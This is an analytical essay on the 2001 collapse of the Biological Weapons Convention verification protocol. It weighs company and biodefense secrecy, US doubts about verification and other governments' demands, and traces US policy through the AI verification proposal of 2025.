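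Rosenberg doubted that investigations alone would work. Governments would request them so rarely that permanent inspectors would spend years idle and lose their skills. If the organization instead borrowed inspectors when it needed them, they might come from foreign competitors of the plant under investigation. Random visits would have given permanent inspectors enough work to stay in practice, so the organization could have avoided borrowing them. In this respect, the visits would have helped protect company secrets.

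### What inspectors can learn from a refusal

A visit can be informative even when the host refuses to show something, because a refusal may be a sign of guilt. The more often innocent plants refuse, the weaker that sign is.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that inspectors visit 1,000 sites and that 20 of them (2%) are hiding weapons work. Of these guilty sites, 12 (60%) refuse access to something important. The table shows what the inspectors can conclude if the 980 innocent sites refuse often or rarely.

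| Share of innocent sites that refuse | Innocent refusals | Guilty refusals | Chance that a site that refuses is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 392 | 12 | 12 in 404, or about 3% |
| 5% | 49 | 12 | 12 in 61, or about 20% |

When 40% of innocent sites refuse, a refusal raises suspicion from 2% to only 3%, and inspectors have little reason to pursue it. When only 5% of innocent sites refuse, a refusal raises suspicion to 20%, which would justify a request for clarification. Guilty sites behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how often innocent sites refuse. Every honest company that covers a machine to protect a trade secret makes it easier for a weapons maker to do the same.

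Full access would not have been very reassuring either, since 8 of the 20 guilty sites in this illustration refuse nothing. If inspectors see everything they ask for, the chance that a site is guilty falls from 2% to about 1.3% when 40% of innocent sites refuse some access, and to about 0.9% when 5% do.

Mahley expected refusals to be common. He told the Ad Hoc Group that biological companies had so many innocent-looking secrets that they would have to use the draft's protections "extensively." Lacey pointed out that a violator could use managed access as a last resort to keep inspectors away from incriminating evidence.

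Mahley also feared that companies would attract suspicion by using the protections. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that they would use them extensively. If honest plants often withhold access, a refusal gives a fair observer almost no reason to suspect a plant. Mahley's concern makes more sense for unfair observers, such as the countries or competitors he mentioned with "agendas of disruption," whose accusations a company could answer only by giving up secrets or money. They could exploit a refusal even if refusals were common.

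The protocol could have made refusals more informative by requiring hosts that withheld access to offer other evidence. In the illustration, suppose 40% of innocent sites withhold access, but seven in eight of those answer the question another way, for example with partly covered production records, so only 5% of innocent sites leave it open. If guilty sites can offer nothing convincing, an unanswered question raises suspicion to the same 20% as before. If half of the guilty sites that refuse access can produce a convincing false answer, suspicion rises only to about 11%, still far above the 3% when hosts offer no other evidence.

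This is why the change from managed access to host discretion mattered. A company could protect its secret under either rule, but managed access would also have pressed it to answer the question, and inspectors could have learned something from a failure to answer.

### The American standard of verification

American officials judged the protocol by the standard of "effective verification" that Mahley had set out in 1994, which meant detecting a militarily significant violation with high confidence and in time to respond. Lacey doubted that any international organization could meet this standard in biology, because weapons production could fit in a small space inside an ordinary-looking building and an organization could not collect the intelligence needed to establish its purpose.

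Rosenberg agreed that the convention could not be verified in this sense but replied that the protocol had never promised that it would be. She quoted Mahley's testimony of September 2000 that the United States had "never" judged that the protocol would make the convention effectively verifiable, and had sought more transparency about dual-use sites, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat." She thought critics who said that the protocol would not catch every cheater were attacking a straw man.

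Lacey's testimony supports her complaint. He told Congress that the American government had always recognized that no protocol could make the convention verifiable, and that the Clinton administration had aimed for transparency instead. He showed that Tóth's text would not make the convention verifiable, which its negotiators had not expected it to do, but he declined to comment on how much transparency it would achieve or what that transparency would be worth.

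The complaint is less fair as a criticism of Mahley's speech two weeks later. Mahley said that the draft would not improve verification, but he also judged it against the protocol's own aims, saying that it would not increase confidence in compliance and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. He based his claim about deterrence on the argument from twice-removed randomness, which is strong for sites outside the list and much weaker for those on it.

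### The comparison with chemical inspections

Rosenberg concluded that the objection about secrets did "not hold water." Like Harris, she argued that the United States had already accepted more intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty, like the Biological Weapons Convention, covered toxins, including those in the American biodefense program. Many drug plants already came under it because most medicines are made by chemical processes, and its challenge inspections could in principle reach biological plants too.

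Mahley answered that the chemical model did not fit biology. The materials used to make chemical weapons have legitimate uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants produce them. Those plants also need recognizable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. The chemical treaty could therefore require states to declare every such plant and open it to repeated inspections. If an intelligence agency found a plant that a state had not declared, the omission would be suspicious. Almost any sizable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, so leaving one out of a declaration would prove little.

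Smithson's testimony supports Mahley on the technical difference between chemical and biological inspections. Tracking raw materials is much less useful against a biological weapons maker, who can start with a tiny drop of seed culture taken from nature or obtained from one of about 500 registered collections in 59 countries. A chemical inspector would notice corrosion-resistant reactors at a plant whose products didn't need them. Biological inspectors can also look for clues, but they usually have to get inside the plant to find them.

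Mahley still overstated the difference between the chemical treaty and the protocol. Pearson and colleagues noted that the chemical treaty set the frequency of inspections according to risk, and that the many plants making ordinary organic chemicals received far fewer inspections. For those plants, the treaty also relied on occasional visits. The protocol could have matched visits to risk in the same way, and Pearson had suggested in 1999 that inspectors visit biodefense facilities more often than other declared sites.

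The two sides were also answering different questions. The number and appearance of chemical plants help explain why chemical inspections were more useful, but they do not show that biological inspections would expose more secrets. Rosenberg's comparison is good evidence that American companies and defense sites could tolerate international inspectors, though it does not settle the special problems of strains and growth media. Mahley's answer is stronger as an argument about whether inspections justify the risk to secrets, since a government may accept that risk for effective inspections but refuse it for ineffective ones.

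### Whether more access would have helped

Mahley said his government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which it doubted most other countries would accept. He reported that even these inspections would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information." If he was right, the protections for secrets did little harm, because inspectors would have learned little even without them.

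He was right that the information would not be complete. In the illustration with 5,000 sites, inspectors with full access to the 500 declared plants would still learn nothing about the other 4,500. Full access would not change the 1% chance of a visit, because that depends on the number of sites and visits, not on what inspectors may see.

He gave less support for the claim that the information would not be useful. According to Rosenberg, UN inspectors in Iraq became good at spotting features that did not fit a site's stated purpose, although they found it harder to obtain proof. But they had more power than the protocol's visitors would have had, so their experience is evidence about the value of access, not of Tóth's visits.

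Smithson had put the question to 35 specialists from industry, universities, research institutes and defense contractors, some of whom had taken part in the American trial inspections. They thought the draft contained most of the right tools but allowed too few inspectors and too little time. Steven Projan, a research director at the drug company Wyeth-Ayerst, said that four inspectors in two days "couldn't even get through to all of the bathrooms" at his facility. The specialists all agreed that inspections had to distinguish innocent sites from guilty ones. Relying on their advice, Smithson supported the rejection of Tóth's text, but she and the specialists believed that better terms were possible. Nobody had tested those terms in a full field trial.

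More access would therefore have made visits to declared plants more informative, but it could not have solved the problem of undeclared sites. Protecting secrets was a major cause of the shallow visits and a smaller cause of the short list of declared sites. The list was short mainly because people can grow microbes in so many places.

Rosenberg called it "disingenuous" for the United States to demand limits and then complain that the treaty was weak. The two positions are compatible, since a government can need certain limits to protect its secrets and also find that a treaty with those limits is not worth having. But in that case the weakness resulted partly from protecting secrets, and the United States could not fairly count all of it as a separate objection. By Rosenberg's account, US allies gave up stronger provisions to accommodate Washington, which then made further demands.

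## The US rejection in 2001 and US policy since

The United States was hard to satisfy partly because its agencies disagreed about what kind of protocol they wanted. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, described the dispute in *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004). He left that post shortly before Tóth issued his composite text.

### Two ideas of a protocol

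The United States had long doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the convention. For that reason, it blocked proposals for negotiations at the 1991 review conference and agreed only to the expert study, VEREX. According to Ward, the Clinton administration shared this doubt but concluded that a protocol could still deter violations by making biological work more open.

American officials then split over how to do this. One side wanted to adapt the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations, random inspections to check them and a large organization. The other side thought the comparison with chemical weapons was false, and wanted limited declarations and a fairly small organization. Both sides wanted strong challenge investigations, so they were arguing about the measures that would reach ordinary plants and laboratories. Drug companies objected to some of the same measures,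 but Ward traced the officials' split to different views of how far biology resembled chemistry, not to a dispute about secrets.

American policy started close to the second model and moved slowly toward a mixture of the two. By Ward's account, the United States eventually supported declarations by large producers of biological products and random visits to declared sites, provided the visits were meant to increase transparency and not to confirm the declarations. But as late as September 2000, Majak told Congress that the American position did not include routine or random visits. Either the change came very late, or officials from different departments were still describing different policies.

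Ward's account also makes more plausible Rosenberg's claim that the United States decided in 2001 to oppose declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants. If the Clinton administration had accepted declarations by large producers, the Bush administration's opposition to them was a change in policy.

The split encouraged many Western states, and the European Union in particular, to keep pressing for the full chemical model in the hope that like-minded Americans would win the argument in Washington. After the rejection, Mahley said some delegations had ignored American requirements because they expected the United States to drop those requirements at the end of the talks, and that these delegations "erred in their judgment."

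### The policy review of 2001

The Bush administration took office in January 2001 and began reviewing American policy on the protocol. Tóth issued his text on 30 March, before the review was complete. When the Ad Hoc Group met that spring, the United States told the other delegations that it still had serious difficulties, but it would not state an official position until the review was over. Whitehair and Brugger noted that reports had suggested as early as April that the United States would reject the text.

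As Ward explained, a chairman's compromise text had broken the deadlock in talks on both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty. Governments bargained over each draft and won some last concessions before accepting most of it. Tóth hoped to repeat this, but the United States did not offer a list of changes that would have won its support. Other governments also objected, and on 4 May a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran called for a return to the rolling text.

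At its June and July hearings, Congress learned little more than the diplomats had. Before the United States announced its decision, the Arms Control Association reported that the review had recommended rejecting Tóth's text.

On 25 July, a senior State Department official told reporters in Washington that the review had found 37 problems with the draft. The number alone is little evidence about the role of secrecy, because a "problem" could be anything from an awkward clause to a threat to a classified laboratory. The evaluation that Tierney requested in July might have shown how many of the 37 concerned secrets.

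### The statement of 25 July

The Ad Hoc Group's 24th and last session opened on 23 July. The British scholars Pearson, Dando and Sims recorded in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that, over the first two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. Mahley spoke on the third day.

Early in his speech, Mahley gave four reasons for the decision. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would not increase confidence in compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He then went into detail under seven headings.

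| Part of the speech | Main complaint | Where secrets came in |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Visits would not produce useful, accurate and complete information, and nobody could keep a full list of relevant sites | More intrusive measures would increase the risk to legitimate American activities |
| The paradigm | The Chemical Weapons Convention was the wrong model for biology | Not mentioned |
| Biodefense | Declarations would expose too much and still let a violator hide | National security information |
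| On-site activity | Visits could harm innocent sites and would find almost nothing at guilty ones | Company and national security information |
| Constitution and ratification | The text violated conditions for American ratification | He did not list the conditions |
| Export controls | Some states wanted to turn a disarmament treaty into a trade treaty and abolish existing controls | One delegation wanted to delete all references to company secrets |
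| Disturbing negotiating positions | Some proposals would narrow the convention's ban or restrict investigations of disease outbreaks | Not mentioned |

Secrets were central to the parts of Mahley's case on biodefense and on-site activity, and he also used them to support two other parts. But he did not treat them as a sufficient reason to reject the protocol. He asked whether it was "an instrument whose utility outweighs its risk," and he had already concluded that its utility was close to nothing. By that test, he needed to show only a small risk to secrets.

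The passage on ratification is hard to interpret. The President needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty, and Mahley said his delegation had repeatedly explained which terms were necessary to get it. He said the details were familiar to everyone in the room and did not repeat them. He admitted that some of these terms "would theoretically allow abuse" by other states, though he thought any abuse would be obvious. That description would fit a broad right to refuse inspectors access, which could protect secrets as well as constitutional rights.

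His last two sets of complaints were mostly about what other governments wanted, not what Tóth had written. Rissanen (2001) noted this about export controls the same day, in *United States Rejects Protocol*. Tóth had left out the proposals for overturning export refusals. He had also resisted Russia's effort to redefine the convention's terms, and his definitions of a biological weapon and of peaceful purposes only repeated Article I, according to Ward.

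Mahley still had reason to raise these demands, because the governments behind them had not dropped them. That spring, Iran had said there would be no protocol unless the group settled the question of technology transfers. Russia and China had wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks from the draft. Under the consensus rule, any of these governments could have reopened the argument before the group adopted a text.

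Mahley also objected to the proposed organization itself. He argued that visiting all the declared sites regularly, as the chemical weapons inspectors did, would have taken more people with rare skills than any delegation was willing to pay for. He also feared that the organization's work on trade and development would compete with existing international organizations.

### The press conference

Soon after the speech, a reporter asked Mahley how far the decision was linked to strong lobbying by the drug and biotechnology industry. Mahley replied that it was "incorrect" to say the decision was based on such lobbying. He said all government agencies had assessed whether the protocol would meet American security objectives at an acceptable cost. He added that this cost went "much further" than the cost to the drug industry, "although that is indeed a component."

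Mahley denied that the industry had dictated the decision but confirmed that its potential losses had counted. A government can weigh a company's losses without being lobbied, but a lobby can also influence a decision by supplying the government's estimate of those losses. He also pointed out that the industry's published opinions were not "diametrically opposed" to every kind of international agreement. PhRMA's 2000 position supports this, since it accepted some declarations and challenge investigations.

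Another reporter asked whether the United States would have given away more information than it gained. Mahley said the protocol did not adequately protect national security or proprietary information, and that the information the United States received would be useless for judging compliance. He did not claim that the country would have given away more than it gained. His speech followed similar reasoning, in which the risk was unacceptable because of the lack of benefit.

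Mahley was less critical of challenge investigations, which he said were not among the areas that had caused the United States "a great difficulty." These were the most intrusive inspections in the draft, so American objections did not simply increase with the amount of access. The government was more willing to risk exposing secrets when inspectors had a specific suspicion to check.

Mahley did not rule out a future protocol, but said an acceptable one would have to be "radically different." He said that having no protocol was better than having this one, but would not say whether it was better than having any protocol. Asked why the European Union had reached the opposite conclusion, he said the Europeans also saw flaws in the text but thought it would do more good than harm. He attributed the difference to how each side assessed the risks, the environment in which the United States operated,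 and what he considered a more rigorous American assessment of the protocol's value.

Mahley also denied that the rejection was part of a broader retreat from treaties. Reporters had mentioned the Kyoto climate agreement and the treaty limiting missile defenses. He said the problems were substantive, not political, and that he had made the same points when he represented the Clinton administration.

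Secretary of State Colin Powell went further on 29 July, saying that the Clinton administration "probably would have come to the same conclusion." Harris, who had worked for Clinton, replied in a newspaper article that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol, according to Whitehair and Brugger. Ward's account partly supports both. Many of the objections dated from the 1990s, as Mahley said, but American policy had been moving toward random visits and broader declarations. Clinton's agencies never settled their dispute, and the text arrived after he left office, so nobody can know what they would have decided about it.

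### The end of the talks

No delegation replied to Mahley immediately. A few hours later, Canada said it regretted the decision and remained fully committed to a protocol. Japan expressed disappointment, called American participation "imperative" and asked for a few days to reflect. South Africa offered to keep working after the session ended if necessary. Cuba said American "hegemonic" interests were holding the rest of the world hostage and expressed concern about the American biodefense program.

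Press reports had prepared the delegates for a rejection of Tóth's text. According to Rissanen, many were surprised that Mahley was so blunt and that he also seemed to reject any further work on a legally binding protocol. He was slightly more open with reporters but had no alternative to offer. He said American ideas might be ready for the review conference in November.

According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, other countries considered continuing without the United States but quickly rejected the idea. Delegates spent the remaining weeks trying to write a report on the group's work. They agreed on most of it, including a statement that the group's mandate was still valid, but not on whether to blame the United States, even indirectly, for the collapse. The session ended on 17 August without a report.

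### The Fifth Review Conference, 2001 and 2002

The convention's members had hoped to approve the protocol at their Fifth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001. The United States instead presented its own package of measures, none of them legally binding. According to Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC*, Under Secretary of State John Bolton demanded on the last day, 7 December, that the members end the protocol negotiations, which had been idle since August. Most other members, including many close US allies, considered it crucial to continue them.

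The demand blocked the consensus the conference needed to adopt a final declaration, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Tóth, who also presided over this conference, suspended it for almost a year to keep it from failing outright.

Under the consensus rule, American diplomats could have protected US secrets without ending the mandate, by blocking any draft that exposed too much. Ending the mandate would have removed the forum for negotiations and any chance of the "radically different" protocol that Mahley had left open in July.

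By September 2002, the administration wanted even less. *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference* (Boyd, 2002) described talking points that asked allies for a "very short" conference whose only decision would be to meet again in 2006. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, had first suggested a ten-minute meeting. If members tried to do more, the United States would publicly name countries it believed were secretly developing biological weapons. If the conference went on too long, the United States would again demand the end of the Ad Hoc Group.

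Boyd still listed possible harm to the biotechnology industry and to biodefense among the reasons the United States opposed the protocol. But the State Department official she quoted wanted a short conference for other reasons. The official said the meeting could become a "train wreck" and preferred to fight biological weapons in forums where countries with secret weapons programs could not obstruct the work. Bolton argued that traditional arms control was "not workable" for biological weapons. If he was right, better protection for secrets would not have made a protocol acceptable.

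In September 2002, specialists from drug and biotechnology companies and analysts at the Henry L. Stimson Center, a research organization in Washington, published a report that agreed with the rejection of Tóth's text but criticized the American alternatives. The industry specialists were "genuinely puzzled" by such "tepid proposals" after the bioterrorist attacks of 2001, and called for international standards, such as a treaty making work on biological weapons a crime. They did not represent the whole industry, but their report makes it harder to explain American policy after 2001 simply as a response to companies' fears.

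The conference resumed on 11 November 2002. The members had planned two weeks of meetings but finished on 15 November, after less than two hours in full session. Tóth presented a one-page decision, and the Western states told the others to take it or leave it. It provided for annual meetings until the next review conference, each with a fixed agenda:

- in 2003, national laws and the oversight of dangerous microbes;
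- in 2004, the response to alleged attacks and the monitoring of disease;
- in 2005, codes of conduct for scientists.

The agenda drew heavily on the American proposals of November 2001. None of its topics involved compulsory declarations or visits to ordinary plants, so the meetings posed little threat to company or biodefense secrets. They also gave members no forum for discussing compliance. India, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico, Cuba and other states objected but gave way after four days. For the first time, a BWC review conference ended without a final declaration. Meier thought the compromise might have been the best available, and that American allies had shielded Washington by defending it.

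The decision left the Ad Hoc Group's mandate untouched, so the United States had failed to abolish the group but had kept the members from using it. Nicholas Sims, one of Pearson's two coauthors, complained in *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums* (2003) that the conference had abandoned all its other responsibilities.

### The Obama strategy of 2009

The Obama administration also declined to pursue a protocol. On 9 December 2009, Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher told the convention's members in Geneva that the administration had carefully reviewed the earlier efforts and concluded that a legally binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security." President Obama's new strategy against biological threats, which she presented at the meeting, relied instead on voluntary openness and on helping other countries detect and treat disease, which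 would also reduce the damage from natural outbreaks.

Tauscher's stated reason was close to Mahley's first one, that the protocol would not verify compliance. In that sentence she did not mention trade secrets or biodefense. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) suggested that the old worries remained. It warned that inspections could reveal weaknesses in American biodefense or valuable drug industry secrets, and said that "perhaps" the new administration also saw inspections as a burden. This interpretation is weak evidence of what officials thought. Tauscher's words do show that an administration friendlier to arms control could reject a binding protocol without publicly citing secrecy.

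The problem had not become easier with time. The Center noted that biotechnology had advanced quickly and spread around the world, so a verification system would have more to monitor. It also noted that Russia still wanted to define the quantities of germs the convention banned and Iran still wanted to abolish export controls.

### Verification returns to the agenda in 2022

At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification, scientific developments, and peaceful cooperation. Review conferences decide by consensus, so the United States must at least have tolerated the inclusion of compliance and verification, which it had worked to keep off the agenda in 2002.

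The members had agreed to discuss verification, but this did not commit them to accepting inspectors. By December 2025, the group's draft report proposed only another working group on compliance and verification, which would develop concrete measures, "including possible legally binding measures." The members could not agree on the report that month and scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026.

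### The AI verification proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025, President Trump surprised many delegates at the UN General Assembly by announcing that the United States would lead a new campaign among governments to enforce the BWC, built on "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel (2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, called the announcement "unexpected." It sounded like a reversal because the United States had opposed a protocol for 24 years.

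The administration gave few details. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a disarmament specialist who had attended BWC meetings for 29 years, neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons. The United States submitted no working paper on the system when the working group met in Geneva that December.

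American officials held a lunchtime event there on 15 December. According to the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would cover what AI was and how it could help strengthen the "implementation, verification, and assurance" of the convention. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in and compare their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

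DiNanno said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures," but he did not connect verification to AI when he returned to it in his last paragraph. Someone from a nongovernmental organization asked how the organizers would prepare AI for verification and show that it worked. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided the question.

Most of the uses DiNanno listed would not require a foreign inspector to enter a company or a biodefense laboratory. For instance, a program can compare voluntary declarations using only what governments have chosen to report. The officials could therefore promote AI without reopening the dispute over secrets. A system that checked whether a vaccine plant was making weapons would probably need information such as production records or data from sensors inside the plant. Companies would then have much the same reasons to object as in 2001.

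Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concluded that an AI system could not create a verification regime that the members had not agreed to, but argued that it could build trust by improving how they collect, compare and interpret information.

The working group's ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, did not produce a breakthrough on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix, reported progress on a body to review new science and technology, but the old dispute over export controls remained unsettled. It did not list an AI verification system among the results. The convention's UN support staff circulated a seventh revision of the draft report on 27 August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate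 session and some reflections* (2026). The group had five negotiating days left and until December to complete its recommendations for the 2027 review conference.

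## How far secrecy explains the collapse

In July 2001 the United States rejected Tóth's text, and the talks then ended without a protocol. Accounts of the collapse often concentrate on either the US rejection or the negotiators' failure to agree. A 2006 article published by the Arms Control Association said that the United States had "instigated the abrupt halt" to the negotiations. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that the Ad Hoc Group process "failed to agree on a robust regime." Both descriptions are accurate.

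American worries about secrets could have caused the protocol's collapse only if the talks could otherwise have succeeded. If other governments would have blocked the protocol anyway, those worries help explain why the United States rejected it, but not why the talks failed to produce a treaty.

### Pressure from industry

American officials cited company secrets when they defended the decision. On 25 July, the State Department's spokesman listed risks to biodefense, to the intellectual property of the drug and biotechnology industries, and to export controls. Three days later, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told CNN that the protocol would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors go "poking around American pharmaceutical companies." Pearson and colleagues, who quoted both men, replied that the draft did not provide for visits by national inspectors.

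These statements show that officials found the industry's argument useful, but not that companies had pressed them to reject the text. Rosenberg wrote that summer that industry organizations were "lying low" and taking no position on Tóth's text, so that neither side could blame them. Companies could have lobbied in private, but their public caution is little reason to think they dictated the decision.

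Industry more plausibly had an indirect effect, because its demands for limits on access helped to weaken the inspections, which gave officials more reason to doubt that the protocol would work. The Commerce Department worried about harm to business, while the State Department doubted that the protocol would catch violators. Company secrets therefore weakened the case for the protocol both because inspectors might expose them and because protecting them limited what inspectors could learn.

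Even on this account, the US government bears most of the responsibility. Any industry will try to limit the rules it has to follow, and a government has to decide when the national interest justifies overruling it. The US government had also added to the companies' fears by mishandling the Russian visit to Pfizer in 1994.

The behavior of European firms is the best evidence against industry having played a larger role in the collapse. Rosenberg noted that European drug and biotechnology firms, often parts of the same multinational corporations as the American ones, had worked with governments that supported the protocol. The added burden on American companies also looked small. Pearson and colleagues compared the maximum of seven transparency visits a year to the whole United States with the FDA's roughly 22,000 annual inspections.

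A foreign inspector might learn company secrets from a single visit, however few inspections there were. But Sullivan and Gorka (2000), in *The bioweapons convention's impact on bioindustry*, expected managed access to be the solution for drug companies, as it had been for chemical companies. If they were right, protecting company secrets was a problem the negotiators could solve, so it did not justify ending the talks.

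### Biodefense secrecy, and industry as a cover

The Defense Department and the CIA also had secrets, and unlike the drug companies, they were part of the government that made the decision. Their undisclosed research gave them a reason to oppose declarations and visits even if no company had objected.

American negotiators were still trying to limit access a month after President Bush took office. In two working papers of February 2001, they proposed that field investigators be allowed to observe only areas outside buildings, and that a state could refuse to give them a sample. Pearson and colleagues cited these papers in response to Mahley's complaint in July that other governments wanted to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. The proposals would have protected both military and private laboratories, so we cannot tell from them whose secrets the negotiators wanted to protect.

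Biodefense secrecy does not easily explain the timing of the rejection. The Clinton administration had secret projects too, and it responded by trying to change the protocol's text. In October 1998 and June 1999, its delegation proposed detailed wording for the declaration of biodefense programs. All three projects the New York Times disclosed had started under Clinton, and only the plan to make a modified anthrax strain had advanced in early 2001. The claim that such projects influenced the decision to reject the protocol comes from anonymous officials.

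Rosenberg wrote that US officials had "encouraged industry criticism" of the protocol, and she suspected they were using it to hide their own policy concerns. She thought American companies would surely have cooperated if their government had asked them to for the sake of security.

Her claim became more plausible a few weeks later, when the Times revealed that the government had undisclosed projects to protect. Wolfowitz's remark also fits her claim, because his department was responsible for two of the three projects, but he warned the public about inspectors in drug companies.

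However, Rosenberg named no official who had encouraged the companies, and the companies had their own reasons to object. PhRMA had published its concerns by 1998, and American officials and industry executives clashed over the protocol that year, which would be surprising if the officials had been prompting the complaints. By July 2001, the government was also openly citing biodefense, so it could have used the industry to hide particular projects but not its general concern about biodefense. Officials probably took advantage of objections that the companies sincerely held.

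### Doubts about verification

American doubts about verification predated the George W. Bush administration and outlasted it. George H. W. Bush's administration cited them when it blocked negotiations in 1991, Clinton's officials shared them, and Obama's repeated them in 2009. That administrations with different views of arms control all had these doubts suggests that the doubts were sincere.

The doubts also had a technical basis that did not depend on American secrets. Ward pointed out that a single room could hold enough equipment to prepare a devastating attack, and that inspectors might never learn the room existed.

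Pearson and colleagues answered Mahley's speech section by section and concluded that rejecting the protocol was a "huge mistake." On verification, they argued that he had judged the protocol against a purpose the negotiators had never given it. He called uncovering illegal activity a central objective, but that was not in the 1994 mandate. The group's mandate was to strengthen the convention, and the United States had proposed many of the mandate's elements.

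Pearson and colleagues also found little sign that the United States had been warning of a fundamental problem for six years, as Mahley said it had. In July 1998, the United States joined 28 other countries in a paper that called for declarations, visits, investigations and an organization with a small permanent staff. Tóth's text contained all four. The United States submitted about 16 of the more than 450 working papers the Ad Hoc Group received, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. Most of the American papers proposed changes to particular provisions, and Pearson and colleagues found none that explained why the whole approach was wrong.

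This is an effective reply to Mahley's version of the history, but it does not show that the doubts were insincere. Ward's account of divided agencies could also explain the thin record. A delegation whose agencies disagree about the basic design of a treaty can propose very little and cannot announce that the design is wrong. It can still sign a general statement in favor of visits, because each agency can interpret the statement in its own way.

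The doubts had lasted for at least ten years, and for most of that time the United States had negotiated in spite of them, so something else must have changed in 2001.

### Hostility to arms treaties

The obvious change was the new Bush administration. Rosenberg thought its true motive was ideological. In her account, it believed that arms control treaties could not provide perfect security and that they limited America's freedom to act, so the country was better off without them. She saw the same belief in its opposition to the Kyoto climate agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

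Its behavior over the protocol was consistent with this. Rosenberg reported that both Tóth and the allied delegations that went to Washington to argue for the text received a "cool brush-off." Ideology also helps explain why Mahley rejected the text "even with changes," since a government concerned only about company or biodefense secrets could have asked for more protection for them.

But Rosenberg's own account complicates this explanation. She wrote that Mahley, who had also represented the Clinton administration, proposed and directed the policy review. He had been calling the protocol outmoded for some time and wanted a new, narrower mandate. She also wrote that many of the mid-level officials who shaped American positions under Clinton were holdovers from earlier administrations. The new leadership therefore only had to side with existing skeptics in an argument that Clinton's White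 House had left unsettled.

### The dispute over export controls

The third risk on the State Department's list concerned the Australia Group and other export controls. Article III of the convention forbids members from helping anyone obtain biological weapons, and Western governments carried out this duty by refusing to sell sensitive equipment to countries they suspected. Many developing countries saw these refusals as a breach of Article X, which covers peaceful exchange.

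According to Ward, Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to replace national controls with a system in which an exporting state would have had to grant a license whenever the buyer's government promised to use the item peacefully. If the exporter refused and consultations failed, a panel of independent experts would have decided the case by binding majority vote. Members would also have had to "invalidate" existing control groups that the four countries considered discriminatory, which meant the Australia Group.

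This proposal threatened intelligence secrets, which were separate from those of drug companies and biodefense programs. Suppose an informant tells a government that a foreign vaccine institute is secretly making weapons, and the government refuses to sell the institute a fermenter. To defend the refusal, the government would have to show the panel that the institute was doing prohibited work. It could reveal what the informant had said, perhaps endangering the informant, or keep quiet and probably have to ship the fermenter.

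Tóth left this system out of his text. His Article 7 instead required each state to review its rules on transfers and establish new ones if necessary. According to Rosenberg, the article's guidelines gave each state full discretion and included no binding arbitration, so she called the American objection a "red herring." Pearson and colleagues complained that Mahley had objected to another delegation's speech rather than to anything in the text.

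They were right about the text, but on 7 May 2001 nine states, including China, India, Iran and Mexico, repeated their call for legally binding export guidelines in the protocol. Even so, Mahley did not have to reject the whole draft in July to block those guidelines. The group worked by consensus, so the United States could have waited and refused any text that weakened its export controls.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

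Ward argued that the protocol would have failed whatever the United States did. In his view, the 1994 mandate had put incompatible aims into one negotiation, and the consensus rule let any government block agreement until its own demands were met. He thought Western states would eventually have had to accept a protocol that damaged the convention or leave the talks. He concluded that there was "no basis" for holding the United States ultimately responsible.

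Russia was his main example. In 1995 it proposed to define more than a dozen of the convention's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes." An angry Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to count a laboratory as compliant if it held less than a set quantity of germs, although a weapons program could have kept its stocks below the limit.

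Russia's first proposal on challenge investigations would have let only the UN Security Council authorize them, which would have given Russia a veto. A later version excluded evidence from defectors. Ward suspected that Russia was protecting an ongoing illegal weapons program. If so, secrecy was also an obstacle on the Russian side, but its purpose was to hide a violation rather than to protect a lawful laboratory. His evidence was mostly the proposals, and he admitted that the motives of China and Iran, which also wanted to restrict investigations, were harder to determine.

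Pakistan said it would support the protocol only if it included a right to refuse a challenge investigation on "national security" grounds, a demand that an American security official might have sympathized with. Any violator could have used that right to keep inspectors out.

Ward's best evidence that the talks were stuck before Mahley spoke is the joint statement of 4 May 2001, in which China, Pakistan, Iran and others asked to go back to the rolling text and listed the "wide differences" that remained. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen 2001) records that Tóth opened the final session eleven weeks later with an almost identical list of unfinished work.

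| Joint statement of 4 May | Tóth's list of 23 July |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Definitions of terms |
| What triggers a declaration | Declarations |
| Clarification visits | Follow-up after declarations |
| How the Executive Council decides on investigations | Investigations |
| Transfers and export regulation | Measures to carry out Article III |
| Entry into force | Entry into force |

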